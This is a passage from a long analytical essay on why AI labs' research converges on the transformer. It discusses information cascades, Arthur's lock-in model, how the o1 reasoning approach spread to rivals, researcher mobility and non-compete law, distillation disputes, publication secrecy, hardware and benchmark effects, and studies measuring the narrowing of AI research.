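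Akcigit and Liu suggest paying firms to report dead ends. The payment has to go through a third party, because a buyer who has seen the information no longer needs to pay for it. If the safe line's net return is $10 million, payments of $4.7 million to the slower firm and $1.8 million to the faster one would be enough, and would recover $22 million. The scheme requires firms to prove that they have reached a dead end, which is much harder in AI than in their model.

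### How a research community can avoid settling too soon

Philosophers of science have asked what keeps some researchers working on an unpopular theory. Philip Kitcher argued in 1990 that vanity helps. The lecture slides *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013) summarise his result as showing that scientists who want fame may do better science as a group than scientists who only want the truth.

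For example, suppose that ten scientists can choose between two methods. Each of the first five people on the better method adds 12 percentage points to its chance of working, and each of the first five on the other adds 8. Further people add nothing. If all ten choose the better method, the chance of success is 60%. Now suppose that each method that works makes one randomly chosen user famous. Three of the ten will move to the less crowded method, where their chance of fame is higher, and the chance that at least one method works rises to 70%. An even split would give 76%. Competition for credit produces more variety than there would be if everyone chose the better method, but less than is ideal. Dasgupta and Maskin found the same for firms.

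Kevin Zollman modeled scientists who, unlike Kitcher's, have to learn the odds, and who collect data only on the method they currently believe in. Suppose a new method works 55% of the time and the old one 50%. Ten trials of the new method will produce four or fewer successes about a quarter of the time, which makes it look worse than the old one. If everybody sees those ten trials, everybody may drop the new method, and then nobody collects the data that would have corrected the mistake. Zollman (2007), in *The communication structure of epistemic communities*, found in computer simulations that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about one another's results, because some of them miss the unlucky trials and keep testing the new method. However, a poorly connected community takes longer to agree.

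Stubbornness has a similar effect, because scientists who start out with extreme beliefs keep working on a theory through a run of bad results. But a community needs variety only until it has tested its options properly. The online note *transient diversity* quotes a warning from Zollman's 2010 paper that isolation and stubbornness together make the variety "too stable". People then go on disagreeing after the evidence should have settled the matter.

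Later work has made the case for isolation look weaker. According to *What is the Zollman effect?* (2020), a blog post on Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor's *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), isolation helps only on hard problems, where the better option is hard to identify. On easier problems, people can share everything and still find the right answer. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2023) adds that the mechanisms that create variety can also delay agreement on a theory that deserves it.

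Frontier AI might well count as a hard problem by this standard. A handful of labs can afford large experiments, each can run only a few, and an alternative slightly better than the transformer would be hard to recognise. But an alternative ten times better should stand out after a few fair tests, however freely the labs talked to one another. The case for isolating labs from one another is therefore weakest for the most important ideas, provided that somebody tests them.

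### Which model fits AI labs

AI labs see one another's releases but not most of one another's experiments, though they learn about some through publications and people who change jobs. A release reveals more than a decision does in the cascade models, because rivals can test the released AI system. Years of such evidence should have broken a cascade that rested on a few early guesses, so cascades poorly explain the transformer's long dominance. They could better explain a short-lived fashion, in which labs rush to adopt a training method because a rival has invested in it, before anybody has seen results.

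However, the public evidence is lopsided, because each new transformer shows how well transformers work but not how well an alternative would have worked with the same money and effort. Zollman's model captures this better than the cascade models do, because the scientists in it learn only about methods that somebody is using. A field can therefore accumulate many results without discovering that it dropped the better method.

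Akcigit and Liu's assumptions about who knows what are the closest to the labs' situation, in which successes are public but failures and current projects are mostly private. If the safe line is further scaling of transformers and the risky line is an alternative, their model predicts that some labs will abandon the alternative too early because no rival has announced a success. A lab can reasonably treat the lack of announcements as a bad sign only if rivals are working on the alternative. If each lab wrongly assumes that the others have tried an idea and failed, the idea can get a bad reputation without anyone having seriously tested it. The model can't explain why labs would never start on an alternative, though, because it starts both firms on the risky line.

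Secrecy about failures also has an advantage that Akcigit and Liu leave out, because their model assumes that every dead end a firm finds is real. Suppose a good alternative has a 30% chance of failing a lab's test through bad luck. If the first lab to test it publishes the failure and everyone else gives up, the field misses the idea 30% of the time. If three labs test it independently and in secret, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. When the idea really is bad, secrecy wastes two tests. Many failures in AI are probably closer to bad luck than to proof that the idea is bad, since a method can fail because the team chose poor settings or stopped too soon.

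## How job moves, papers and leaks spread ideas between labs

When a lab turns a discovery into a product, its rivals can use the product too and learn from it. They may learn only that something works, or also the general method, or even the details they would need to repeat it, such as the training data and settings. If these details spread quickly, labs that began with different research may not stay different for long.

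### From o1 to R1 in 130 days

Reasoning models are the clearest example with known dates. These are language models trained with reinforcement learning to write out a long chain of thought before answering. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first well-known one, on 12 September 2024. In the announcement, OpenAI reported that the full o1 model solved 74% of the problems in a difficult school mathematics competition, compared with 12% for GPT-4o, and that accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and more time to think. Rivals therefore knew from the first day that the approach worked and roughly what it was. OpenAI did not publish the algorithm or the training tasks. It also hid the model's raw chain of thought from users, citing competitive advantage as one reason.

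| Date | Days since o1-preview | What rivals released |
|---|---|---|
| 20 November 2024 | 69 | DeepSeek's R1-Lite-Preview, an early reasoning model |
| 28 November 2024 | 77 | Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview, which anyone could download |
| 19 December 2024 | 98 | Google's experimental Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking |
| 20 January 2025 | 130 | DeepSeek-R1, with its parameters and a paper on its training |

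DeepSeek reported that R1 solved 79.8% of the same competition's problems, slightly more than the latest version of o1 did. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI a few months before it released o1, told Patel that o1 and R1 both "ostensibly" learn in the same simple way, from a grade on the finished solution.

DeepSeek had begun relevant research before September 2024, though. In February of that year it published DeepSeekMath, a paper that introduced the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1. OpenAI had also published research in 2023 on grading each step of a mathematical solution. So the 130 days probably include some research that DeepSeek would have done anyway, and o1 may mainly have led it to do more of that research sooner.

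OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on outputs from OpenAI's models. When *Nature* later reviewed a version of the R1 paper, DeepSeek told the reviewers that it hadn't trained R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, although R1's base model had been trained on web pages that may have included some AI-written text. OpenAI hid o1's raw reasoning, so copying it would have been difficult.

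The working details spread much faster once DeepSeek published them. Four days after the R1 paper, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, announced that it had reproduced the main effect for less than $30, using a small model and a number puzzle. This was far easier than building R1, but the team no longer had to guess which method to try.

The history of the transistor suggests that well-prepared rivals may need to know only that something is possible. Dasgupta and Maskin cite an estimate, from a 1978 history by Braun and MacDonald, that 25 organisations needed only that knowledge to make a transistor. Nobody can check the number, because it describes something that didn't happen. But the reasoning fits o1 well. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google already had the chips, the staff and good language models, so they mainly lacked confidence that reinforcement learning on long chains of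 thought would repay a large investment.

Sutskever thinks a future breakthrough would likewise show rivals that something different is possible. He told Patel that companies will probably converge on one technical approach eventually. If they do, a lab that discovers an alternative to the transformer would add variety to the field only until its rivals caught up.

### Papers and reverse engineering

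A research paper can reveal the general method and most of the working details on the day it appears, but rivals still need time to use them. Google researchers published the transformer design in June 2017, and OpenAI released its first GPT model, which used it, a year later. DeepSeek published the design and parameters of its V3 model in December 2024, and Moonshot released Kimi K2, built on a very similar architecture, in July 2025. Moonshot could read about V3 in an afternoon, so it must have spent most of those six or seven months on other work, including training a very large model.

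People who download a model can see how many layers it has and what kind of attention it uses, even without a paper, but not the data or failed experiments behind it. If the model is available only through a paid service, outsiders can work out much less. Carlini and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, sent carefully chosen queries to two of OpenAI's older models and recovered their entire final layer for under $20. They also found the width of the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo, meaning how many numbers it uses to represent each word. But the final layer is a small part of a model and contains almost nothing about how the company trained it. This method can confirm that a rival is using a familiar design, but it would be a poor way to learn a new one.

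### Researchers who change employers

Researchers who change labs can carry knowledge that was never published. According to Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026), the most sought-after researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments and the ability to recruit other scientists. They also know about dead ends that their old employer kept quiet. A new colleague can pass on this knowledge in conversation within days, although making a method work with another lab's software and chips may take months.

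In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the transformer paper and co-leader of Google's Gemini models, left Google for OpenAI. 字母榜's *Transformer之父离开谷歌，奥特曼等了他十年* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, announced him as the company's new head of architecture research. Google had brought Shazeer back from his start-up, Character.AI, less than two years earlier, for a reported $2.7 billion that also paid for a licence to the start-up's technology (Kahn, *Defections from Google DeepMind prompt questions about Alphabet’s efforts*, 2026). Shazeer can't lawfully take Gemini's code or confidential plans with him, but he knows which designs his old team tried. That knowledge will probably affect what he asks OpenAI's researchers to test, even if he never mentions Gemini.

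Days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper said he was leaving Google DeepMind for Anthropic. Jumper shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Kahn links the hire to Anthropic's plan to do more work in biology. If Kahn is right, the hire broadens Anthropic's research but also makes it more like Google DeepMind's. Researchers who start companies to pursue other paradigms are more likely to add variety to the field.

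The best available figures on moves between labs come from Zeki Data, a British company that used public information to track 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that 60% of those who left Google DeepMind in the previous 12 months went to three competitors, Anthropic (25%), Meta (21%) and OpenAI (14%). DeepMind was still hiring about two people for each one who left, down from 12 in 2023.

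Zeki also estimates that Anthropic's research and engineering staff has grown by 152% a year since 2022, OpenAI's by 97% and DeepMind's by 27%. After a year of 152% growth, at least 60% of a lab's staff are newcomers, compared with at least 21% after a year of 27% growth. Many newcomers will have learned their habits elsewhere, but the figures don't measure how many came from rival labs or what they brought with them.

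### Why Californian labs can't stop people leaving

A non-compete clause bars employees from joining a rival for some time after they leave. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, has refused to enforce nearly all such clauses since 1872. The legal scholar Ronald Gilson argued in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts* (1999) that this rule helped Silicon Valley overtake the technology companies around Boston. Massachusetts enforced non-competes, so engineers there couldn't move between rivals as freely, and knowledge spread more slowly.

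Companies in both states could still sue a former employee for taking trade secrets, but these cases are expensive, and it is hard to prove where a secret ends and an engineer's general experience begins. California adopted its rule long before it had a computer industry, so technology companies can't have been the reason for it. That makes Gilson's argument more convincing, but the two regions differed in many other ways that could also explain what happened.

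In *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer tested part of the argument using monthly survey data on college-educated American men. Those in Silicon Valley's computer industry changed employers more often than those in computer clusters outside California. The rate was similar in California's other computer clusters, which suggests the law contributed. Outside the computer industry, however, Californians didn't change jobs more often than people elsewhere. The law seems to matter most in industries where workers already have a strong reason to change jobs.

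Michigan provides a cleaner test because it began allowing non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when it rewrote its competition law. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2009) found in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* that inventors there then became about 8% less likely to change jobs, relative to inventors in states that still banned the clauses.

This research counts job moves, but none of it measures whether companies' research became more alike. Job moves could even make that research more varied. In Fallick and colleagues' account, many companies try different designs, and workers then move to whichever company has found the best one. Free movement reduces the harm from choosing the wrong design, which could encourage companies to try unusual ones. But AI researchers often move before anybody knows which design is best, and they may take the same half-tested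 ideas from lab to lab.

Labs outside California have more control over job moves. Fortune (2025) reported that London-based Google DeepMind was holding some researchers to non-competes of six to 12 months. Even six months is longer than the gap between o1-preview and R1, so a researcher's newest knowledge could be out of date by the time a rival can use it.

### Training on a rival's outputs

A lab can also copy some of what a rival's model does, without finding out how the rival built it, by training its own model on the rival model's outputs. This is called distillation, and companies routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude without permission. Anthropic attributed more than 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000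 to DeepSeek, and said the three used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts in total.

Anthropic released a new Claude model while it was still watching MiniMax, and says MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. MiniMax would have needed more time to train on the outputs it was collecting. Even so, a lab that can start learning from a rival's model the day after its release has much less need to find out how the rival made it.

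Anthropic says that the labs wanted Claude's answers as training examples and could also use Claude to write new tasks for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek asked Claude to grade answers against a list of criteria, so that the grades could serve as rewards in training DeepSeek's own model. It also asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer.

Anthropic identified the labs from internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies, but outsiders can't see most of that evidence. Anthropic also supports limits on chip sales to China and used the accusations to argue for them, which gives it a reason to emphasise how much Chinese labs depend on American models. But Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, job advertisements and other documents, also found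 that Chinese organisations were using increasingly sophisticated ways to train on American models' outputs. OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation in September (Ruberry, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, 2026). Reuters notes that distillation isn't illegal, but Anthropic complained that the labs had broken its terms of service and its ban on use from China.

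Distillation makes models behave alike, even if their designs differ. A lab could train something other than a transformer on Claude's answers, which might help a new architecture catch up faster than learning everything from scratch. Distillation probably reduces variety more by discouraging research. If a lab can copy a rival's programming ability, it has less reason to look for its own way of teaching a model to program, and might never find a better one.

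ByteDance may be a useful exception. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If ByteDance kept to the ban and its models make different mistakes from other Chinese labs' models, that would be some evidence that distillation reduces variety.

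### Leaks, theft and lawsuits

Leaks to the press usually reveal little more than that a project exists. News reports in November 2023 described an OpenAI project called Q* that could solve simple mathematical problems, and reports in July 2024 linked it to a reasoning project code-named Strawberry. Rivals therefore had hints about o1 ten months before its release. They could not tell from those reports how good it was, and the first competing models appeared only after OpenAI released o1.

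Stolen files can contain all the working details, and copying them takes minutes. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Ding had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly working with Chinese technology companies. Such files might help a company build a better data centre, but they contain little about which research ideas to try next.

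It is harder to sue a rival over knowledge that a new employee brought with them. Elon Musk's company xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that OpenAI had hired xAI's staff to obtain its secrets. A judge dismissed the first version of the complaint in February 2026 because it didn't describe wrongdoing by OpenAI itself, but let xAI amend it. As Gilson's argument would predict, the law seems better at punishing people who take files than at stopping companies from learning through the people they hire.

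### Whether secrecy makes labs' research less alike

Labs publish less than they used to. In 2025 Google DeepMind began delaying some strategically important papers on generative AI by six months and made its internal review tougher. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size, training data volume or training time of several of their largest systems.

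The months after o1-preview partly support the idea that labs will do more varied work when they can't read about one another's methods. While OpenAI's method was secret, researchers elsewhere tried several ways to reproduce the results. Some used tree search, in which a model explores many branching lines of reasoning, as a chess program explores moves. Others trained a second model to grade each step. DeepSeek reported in the R1 paper that it had tried both without much success. Many researchers then took up its simpler method, which reduced the number of approaches in use. Openness also made two labs more alike when Moonshot used DeepSeek's published architecture.

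But the labs' approaches differed only in the details. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Google worked on the same problem as OpenAI, also using transformers and reinforcement learning, because the release of o1 had shown them which direction to pursue. A lab can't sell a product without revealing what the product does, so secrecy varies labs' methods more than their goals.

The AI Index also calls the leading models "nearly indistinguishable" at the technical frontier, even though labs now disclose less. This is only weak evidence against the idea that secrecy makes labs' research diverge, because labs could reach similar performance by different methods, and they no longer disclose the information needed to check.

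Secrecy may also lead more people to change jobs. Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that DeepMind's staff losses coincided with its stricter publication rules. Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026), in *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, studied 150,000 computer scientists and found that papers at AI conferences predict a move to a top technology company more strongly than a move to a university. Researchers who can't publish lose one of the best ways to impress future employers, and might leave while their work is still new. Better pay and shares in companies about to go public could explain many of these departures, so the size of secrecy's effect is unclear.

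Alternatives to the transformer probably suffer most from secrecy. An improvement to a transformer soon appears in a product, where rivals notice it. An alternative that isn't yet good enough to sell can spread only through papers and people, so if a lab stops publishing such work, its rivals see no sign that the idea is promising. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* makes the related point that private research has slowed the exchange of ideas that once helped the field grow.

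The transformer spread through a paper. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) reproduces a Financial Times passage in which a DeepMind researcher says, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." If Google found a successor today, its rivals might first learn of it from a product. OpenAI told its own rivals that o1 relied on reinforcement learning. Without a similar hint, Google's rivals would know that something better was possible but would have to search for it among many untested designs, and catching up could take them much longer than 130 days.

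## How skills, funding, chips and benchmarks favour the transformer

Labs would have reasons to do similar research even if they never learned anything from one another. They hire from the same universities, raise money from many of the same investors, train their models on similar chips and compare results on the same public tests. Since 2017, universities have taught the transformer to a generation of students, and engineers have worked to make it run faster. A team that chooses a transformer benefits from this work, and its own additions make the transformer a slightly better choice for the next team.

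### Arthur's model of lock-in

The economist Brian Arthur studied this kind of feedback in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). In his model, people choose one at a time between two new technologies and keep what they chose. Half naturally prefer the first and half the second, but each technology improves as more people use it.

Suppose that research teams are choosing between the transformer and an alternative. Each team values the design it prefers at 10 and the other at 7.5. Every earlier team that chose a design adds 1 to that design's value. At first, each team picks the design it prefers, so the lead depends on who happens to choose next. But once the transformer is three teams ahead, even a team that prefers the alternative gets 0.5 more from the transformer. That team chooses the transformer, which increases the lead, so every later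 team chooses it too.

Arthur calls this lock-in. In this example it sets in after an average of nine choices, and the two designs are equally likely to win. If the first two teams both happen to prefer the transformer, its chance of winning rises to 83%.

In Arthur's model, the popular technology has become the better choice for each new user, whereas in an informational cascade everybody may be wrong about which choice is better.

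The technology that everyone adopts may still be the worse choice for the group as a whole. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), an earlier version of the paper, points out that this can easily happen when two technologies improve at different rates. Suppose that technology A starts at 10 and gains 1 with each user, while B starts at 8 and gains 2. The first person chooses A, and so does everyone else. After ten users, A is worth 20 to the next person. B is still worth 8, but it would have been worth 28 if those ten people had chosen it. Anyone who wanted people to switch to B would have to pay the next user 12 to choose it, the one after that 10, and so on, for a total of 42 before B caught up.

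Arthur assumes that nobody owns either technology, so nobody can profit from making those payments. An AI company that owned a promising alternative might consider 42 worth paying, unless rivals could copy the result as soon as it worked. Arthur also notes that two technologies can share a market once extra users stop improving them. Lock-in to the transformer should therefore weaken if further work stops improving it.

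### What researchers know and what investors fund

A researcher who can train transformers can work on many subjects. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes how engineers apply nearly the same design to text, images cut into patches, and sound recordings converted into charts of their frequencies. Someone who moves from image recognition to language keeps most of their skills, and a lab that builds transformers has plenty of candidates. A lab with an unfamiliar design has to train its own staff, who may worry that no other employer will want what they learn.

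Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, tracked 3.7 million computer scientists and sorted their work into AI, computer systems and theory. Of 918,862 moves between these areas since 1990, 54% were into AI, and each year AI gained more people than it lost. Mid-career researchers who published more than most of their colleagues were the most likely to move. But AI includes much more than transformers, so these figures are only a rough guide to the skills people are acquiring.

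Investment is concentrated too. *Beyond the Transformer* (2026), an account by MUIP, a Japanese bank's venture capital arm, of an event it held, cites figures from the research company CB Insights. Half of the world's start-up investment in 2025 went to AI companies, and half of that went to six of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

Llion Jones, who co-wrote the transformer paper, thinks all this money and talent has made research narrower. VentureBeat reports that in a talk at the TED AI conference in October 2025, he blamed investors who want returns and researchers who need to stand out in a crowded field. He said anyone doing standard AI research has to assume that three or four other groups are doing something very similar, so people rush their papers and choose safe projects. The transformer itself came out of lunch conversations, with no pressure from managers to work on anything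 in particular. Jones also recalled the researchers who were still making small improvements to recurrent neural networks, the previous leading design, just before the transformer made that work seem irrelevant.

In the same talk, Jones said that there was "plenty of very important work to be done" on current technology, but that the field had enough people and money to explore more as well. In March 2026 he told MUIP's audience that he hadn't become anti-transformer, and suggested giving a few teams 5% to 10% freedom to do research without pressure. He has a commercial interest in this argument because he co-founded Sakana AI, which works on alternatives.

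His case is stronger for the share of research that is unusual than for the amount. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, count 2,445 papers at five leading AI conferences in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025. With eight times as many papers, an approach whose share fell by three-quarters would still have twice as many as before. Money may therefore have narrowed the field's focus while paying for more unusual research than ever. However, alternatives now compete with a transformer that has had far more work put into it, so they may need more research than they once did to be judged fairly.

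### The hardware lottery

In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, rather than because it is better than competing ideas. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) recounts that many of the key ideas in deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, date from the 1950s and 1980s, but that researchers couldn't use them on a large scale until the 2010s. The graphics processing units (GPUs) that made this possible came from the video games industry.

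A GPU performs thousands of multiplications at once. This suits the transformer well because, during training, the transformer processes all the words of a text together by multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. A traditional recurrent network reads the words in order, so each step has to wait for the previous one and much of the chip sits idle. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) argues that it is no coincidence that the most popular machine learning methods rely on the operation GPUs do best.

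Labs pay for time on chips, so a design that needs less arithmetic can still cost more. Suppose an alternative needs half as many operations as a transformer but performs them at a third of the speed. Training it takes 50% longer and costs 50% more. Better software might remove the difference, but engineers have little reason to write it until the design looks promising, which it won't while it costs 50% more.

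Nvidia, the leading GPU company, also supplies CUDA, the software that most AI programmers use to run their code on its chips. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), CUDA and the tools built around it make switching so costly that Nvidia keeps its lead even where a rival's chip is as fast or faster. In 2022 Nvidia added the Transformer Engine to its H100 chip. It speeds up low-precision arithmetic, which model designs other than the transformer can also use.

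More specialised chips would be a bigger obstacle. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) quotes Hooker's warning that such chips make it "increasingly costly to stray off of the beaten path of research ideas". Its example is text diffusion, in which a model drafts a whole passage and then refines it repeatedly. That method might be better in the long run but lose out because nobody builds efficient hardware for it.

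The hardware lottery affects some alternatives more than others. New designs built around matrix multiplication are affordable to test on existing chips. Using the same chips also speeds up short-term progress, because everyone works on ideas they can try immediately. The designs that differ most from the transformer would add the most variety, but they are also the most likely to be disadvantaged.

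### Benchmarks and "epistemic monoculture"

Researchers compare AI systems by their scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) traces the importance of benchmarks to a funding crisis. Until the late 1980s, AI researchers pursued many rival theories of intelligence, with large government grants and little oversight. When the results disappointed, funding fell, and the US government steered the field towards measurable progress on tasks of military and commercial interest.

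Benchmarks worked very well because newcomers could see what counted as progress and funders could see what their money produced. Koch and Peterson argue that AI advanced fastest after researchers gave up much of their freedom to set their own goals. The drawback was what they call an epistemic monoculture, in which researchers judge ideas almost entirely by accuracy and pursue a single approach, ever-larger deep learning models. Deep learning does well by this standard because developers can raise its accuracy by adding data and compute, whereas a method that explained its answers better would not score higher for doing so.

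*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) lists several methods that faded quickly from AI research around 2014, including Bayesian networks, which calculate the probabilities of connected events, and boosting, which combines many simple predictors into a good one. Koch and Peterson attribute this partly to benchmarks. Companies still use boosting widely to make predictions from tables of data, so a method can fall out of favour with researchers while it is still useful.

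*The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) describes how first place on a benchmark leaderboard brings a company press coverage, investment, talented staff and customers. Benchmark scores also matter in academic research, because papers have to get past reviewers. Lu and colleagues examined 73,089 reviews and found that reviewers' average confidence in their own judgement fell from 3.9 to 2.9 out of 5 between 2017 and 2025. A reviewer who doesn't fully understand a new method can still check whether its score is higher, so scores may matter more as confidence falls.

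But benchmarks can also help a neglected approach gain acceptance. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning", because statisticians would have kept the test data secret, while AI researchers put it online and competed over it for years. In 2012 AlexNet, a neural network, won the ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Most computer vision researchers had been using other methods, and many of them soon switched. Benchmarks therefore hold back an alternative while it is worse than the leading method, but help it spread quickly once it is better. As in Acemoglu's model, the early stages are the hardest to fund.

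### Has AI research become narrower?

Klinger and colleagues made one of the first careful attempts to measure this. They took the 1.84 million papers posted on the arXiv website by August 2020, picked out those about AI, and used software to sort their contents into several hundred topics. They then measured diversity in three ways.

| Measure | What it captures | Trend |
|---|---|---|
| Balance | How evenly the work is spread across topics | Rose strongly after 2012, then levelled off from 2017 |
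| Weitzman | How different the topics are from one another, however few papers each has | Rose earlier, then mostly levelled off |
| Rao-Stirling | Both of these together | Much the same as balance |

In samples of 1,000 papers, those with company authors were less diverse on every measure. Companies did relatively more work on GPUs, recommendation systems and reinforcement learning, and less on health, ethics and methods outside deep learning. A comparison of 188 individual organisations gave weaker results, and in 13 of 18 versions of the calculation the difference between companies and other organisations could have been due to chance. Google, Microsoft and several famous universities, including Stanford and MIT, were among the narrowest organisations once the calculation allowed for how much they published.

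Klinger and colleagues' data ends more than two years before ChatGPT, and newer studies mostly cover computer science as a whole. Lu and colleagues measured how unevenly researchers used keywords across 7.2 million papers. The Gini coefficient, which would be 0 if researchers used all keywords equally often and close to 1 if they nearly always used the same few, stayed near 0.26 from 1990 until 2017, then rose to 0.33 by 2025. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the words in randomly chosen pairs of papers. Computer science papers became steadily more alike from 2015, though slightly more slowly after 2021, while the similarity of physics and mathematics papers hardly changed.

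The two studies agree that computer science has narrowed, but they disagree about when this began. If papers were already becoming more alike in 2015, the transformer can't have started the trend, although it may have prolonged it. AI's share of computer science papers also grew from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025, so computer science as a whole could have narrowed even if research within AI stayed as varied as before.

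The conference papers in Khanbayov and Kurban's data are a better guide to AI itself. Up to 2022, fewer than 340 a year had "language model" among their keywords. The number rose to 944 in 2023 (8% of the total) and 3,720 in 2025 (19%). So about four-fifths of recent papers at these conferences are mainly about something else, which makes published research look more varied than the labs' products. But keywords describe a paper's topic, so a paper about generating images may well use a transformer without listing it.

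Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ArchSpace*, found 2,919 papers from November 2023 to October 2026 that changed a language model's architecture (its internal design) and tested the result. University and independent researchers working without outside partners wrote about a third of the papers but received less than 10% of the citations. Their average paper therefore got less than a quarter as many citations as the average paper from everyone else.

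The other group includes government bodies and non-profit institutes as well as companies, and Wang and colleagues didn't adjust for the papers' age. Some of the gap may be deserved, since companies can test their ideas on larger models, and people tend to cite the report on a model they use. But Klinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in the earlier data, where AI papers with a company author got about twice as many citations as others, even after allowing for topic. A university team that invented a good alternative to the transformer might struggle to get attention. Wang and colleagues built ArchSpace, a public platform for testing and recording new architectures, partly to address this.

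The survey's count of 2,919 papers in three years also shows that researchers are still experimenting with architecture. But the survey doesn't separate changes to the transformer from attempts to replace it, so it can't show how much of this work explores a fundamentally different approach.

### Lock-in or success?

We would also expect all these figures if the transformer were the best design available. Researchers, investors and chip designers would back it because it worked, and more heavily as it improved. Critics of lock-in theory set a demanding test. An article on path dependence at FindLaw describes lock-in as people staying with an inferior technology even though they know of a better one and switching wouldn't cost much. No complete replacement for the transformer clearly meets that standard today. But the test leaves out technologies like B in the earlier example, which would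 be better only after people had worked on them, because nobody can know in advance that they would be better.

The order of events suggests that language models succeeded before researchers rushed to work on them. Conference papers on these models were rare until 2022, and the rush began after ChatGPT had shown what they could do. That success explains why researchers joined the field, but it does not show whether they would now leave for something better.

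Wang and colleagues describe hybrid models, which replace some of the full attention layers with a substitute that needs less computation, as a mainstream choice. In Arthur's model, everyone who chooses after lock-in picks the winner, so labs' willingness to replace part of the transformer is evidence against a strict version of lock-in. But hybrids still work with the same chips, training data, benchmarks and staff. If lock-in is strong, labs will adopt new designs that keep these inputs and avoid equally promising designs that need different ones. If they adopt both kinds about as readily, the transformer's technical success explains its dominance better than lock-in does.

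The most direct test would be to give a neglected design some of the transformer's advantages, including fast software, an experienced team and plenty of compute. It would probably still be worse at first, so the test should compare how quickly each design improves with the same extra effort. If the neglected design improved much faster, the field has probably worked on it too little, but if it improved no faster, the concentration on transformers would look justified.

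Lu and colleagues argue that variety matters even if concentration is efficient for now, because the next breakthrough will have to combine ideas that the current one hasn't absorbed. They count a noun as an idea if enough papers use it. The share of new ideas jumped after AlexNet in 2012 and again after the transformer in 2017, then declined each time. The number of ideas in use also eventually fell below the plateau of its growth curve, and it fell further after the transformer than after AlexNet. But nouns are a crude measure of ideas, since a word can disappear because researchers have renamed the thing it describes.

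Some variety in research methods may also have little value. Klinger and colleagues acknowledge that academics may stick with older methods out of habit, or because they lack the skills or computers to use newer ones. Helping them carry on with those methods would keep more methods in use without making a successor to the transformer any more likely.

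## Why a new architecture is hard to judge at small scale

A developer can't afford to train a full-size model to test every new architecture, so it tries each one on a small model first. If the small model does better than a transformer trained with the same compute, the developer tries a larger one. If it does worse, the developer may drop the idea. This works well when an improvement helps models of every size equally, but some of the most important improvements have helped large models much more than small ones. A small test can therefore lead a developer to underrate a good architecture or even reject it.

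### How much compute an improvement is worth

Researchers compare methods by their compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a better method cuts the compute needed to reach a given performance. If the new method needs half as many operations as the old one, the gain is 2. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) treats the gain as a function of compute, f(C), defined so that the old method with C operations performs as well as the new method with C/f(C). A lab can measure the gain once on a small model if f(C) is the same at every scale, but if f(C) rises with compute, that measurement will understate the gain at larger scales.

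A language model's prediction error, or loss, never falls to zero, because the next word in a text can't always be predicted. Scaling laws divide loss into a fixed floor and a reducible part, which often follows the formula A × C^−α, where C is compute and α sets how quickly the reducible loss falls as compute grows. If a new method has the same α as the old one, its proportional gain in reducible loss is the same at every scale, but with a larger α the gain keeps growing.

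### From the LSTM to the transformer

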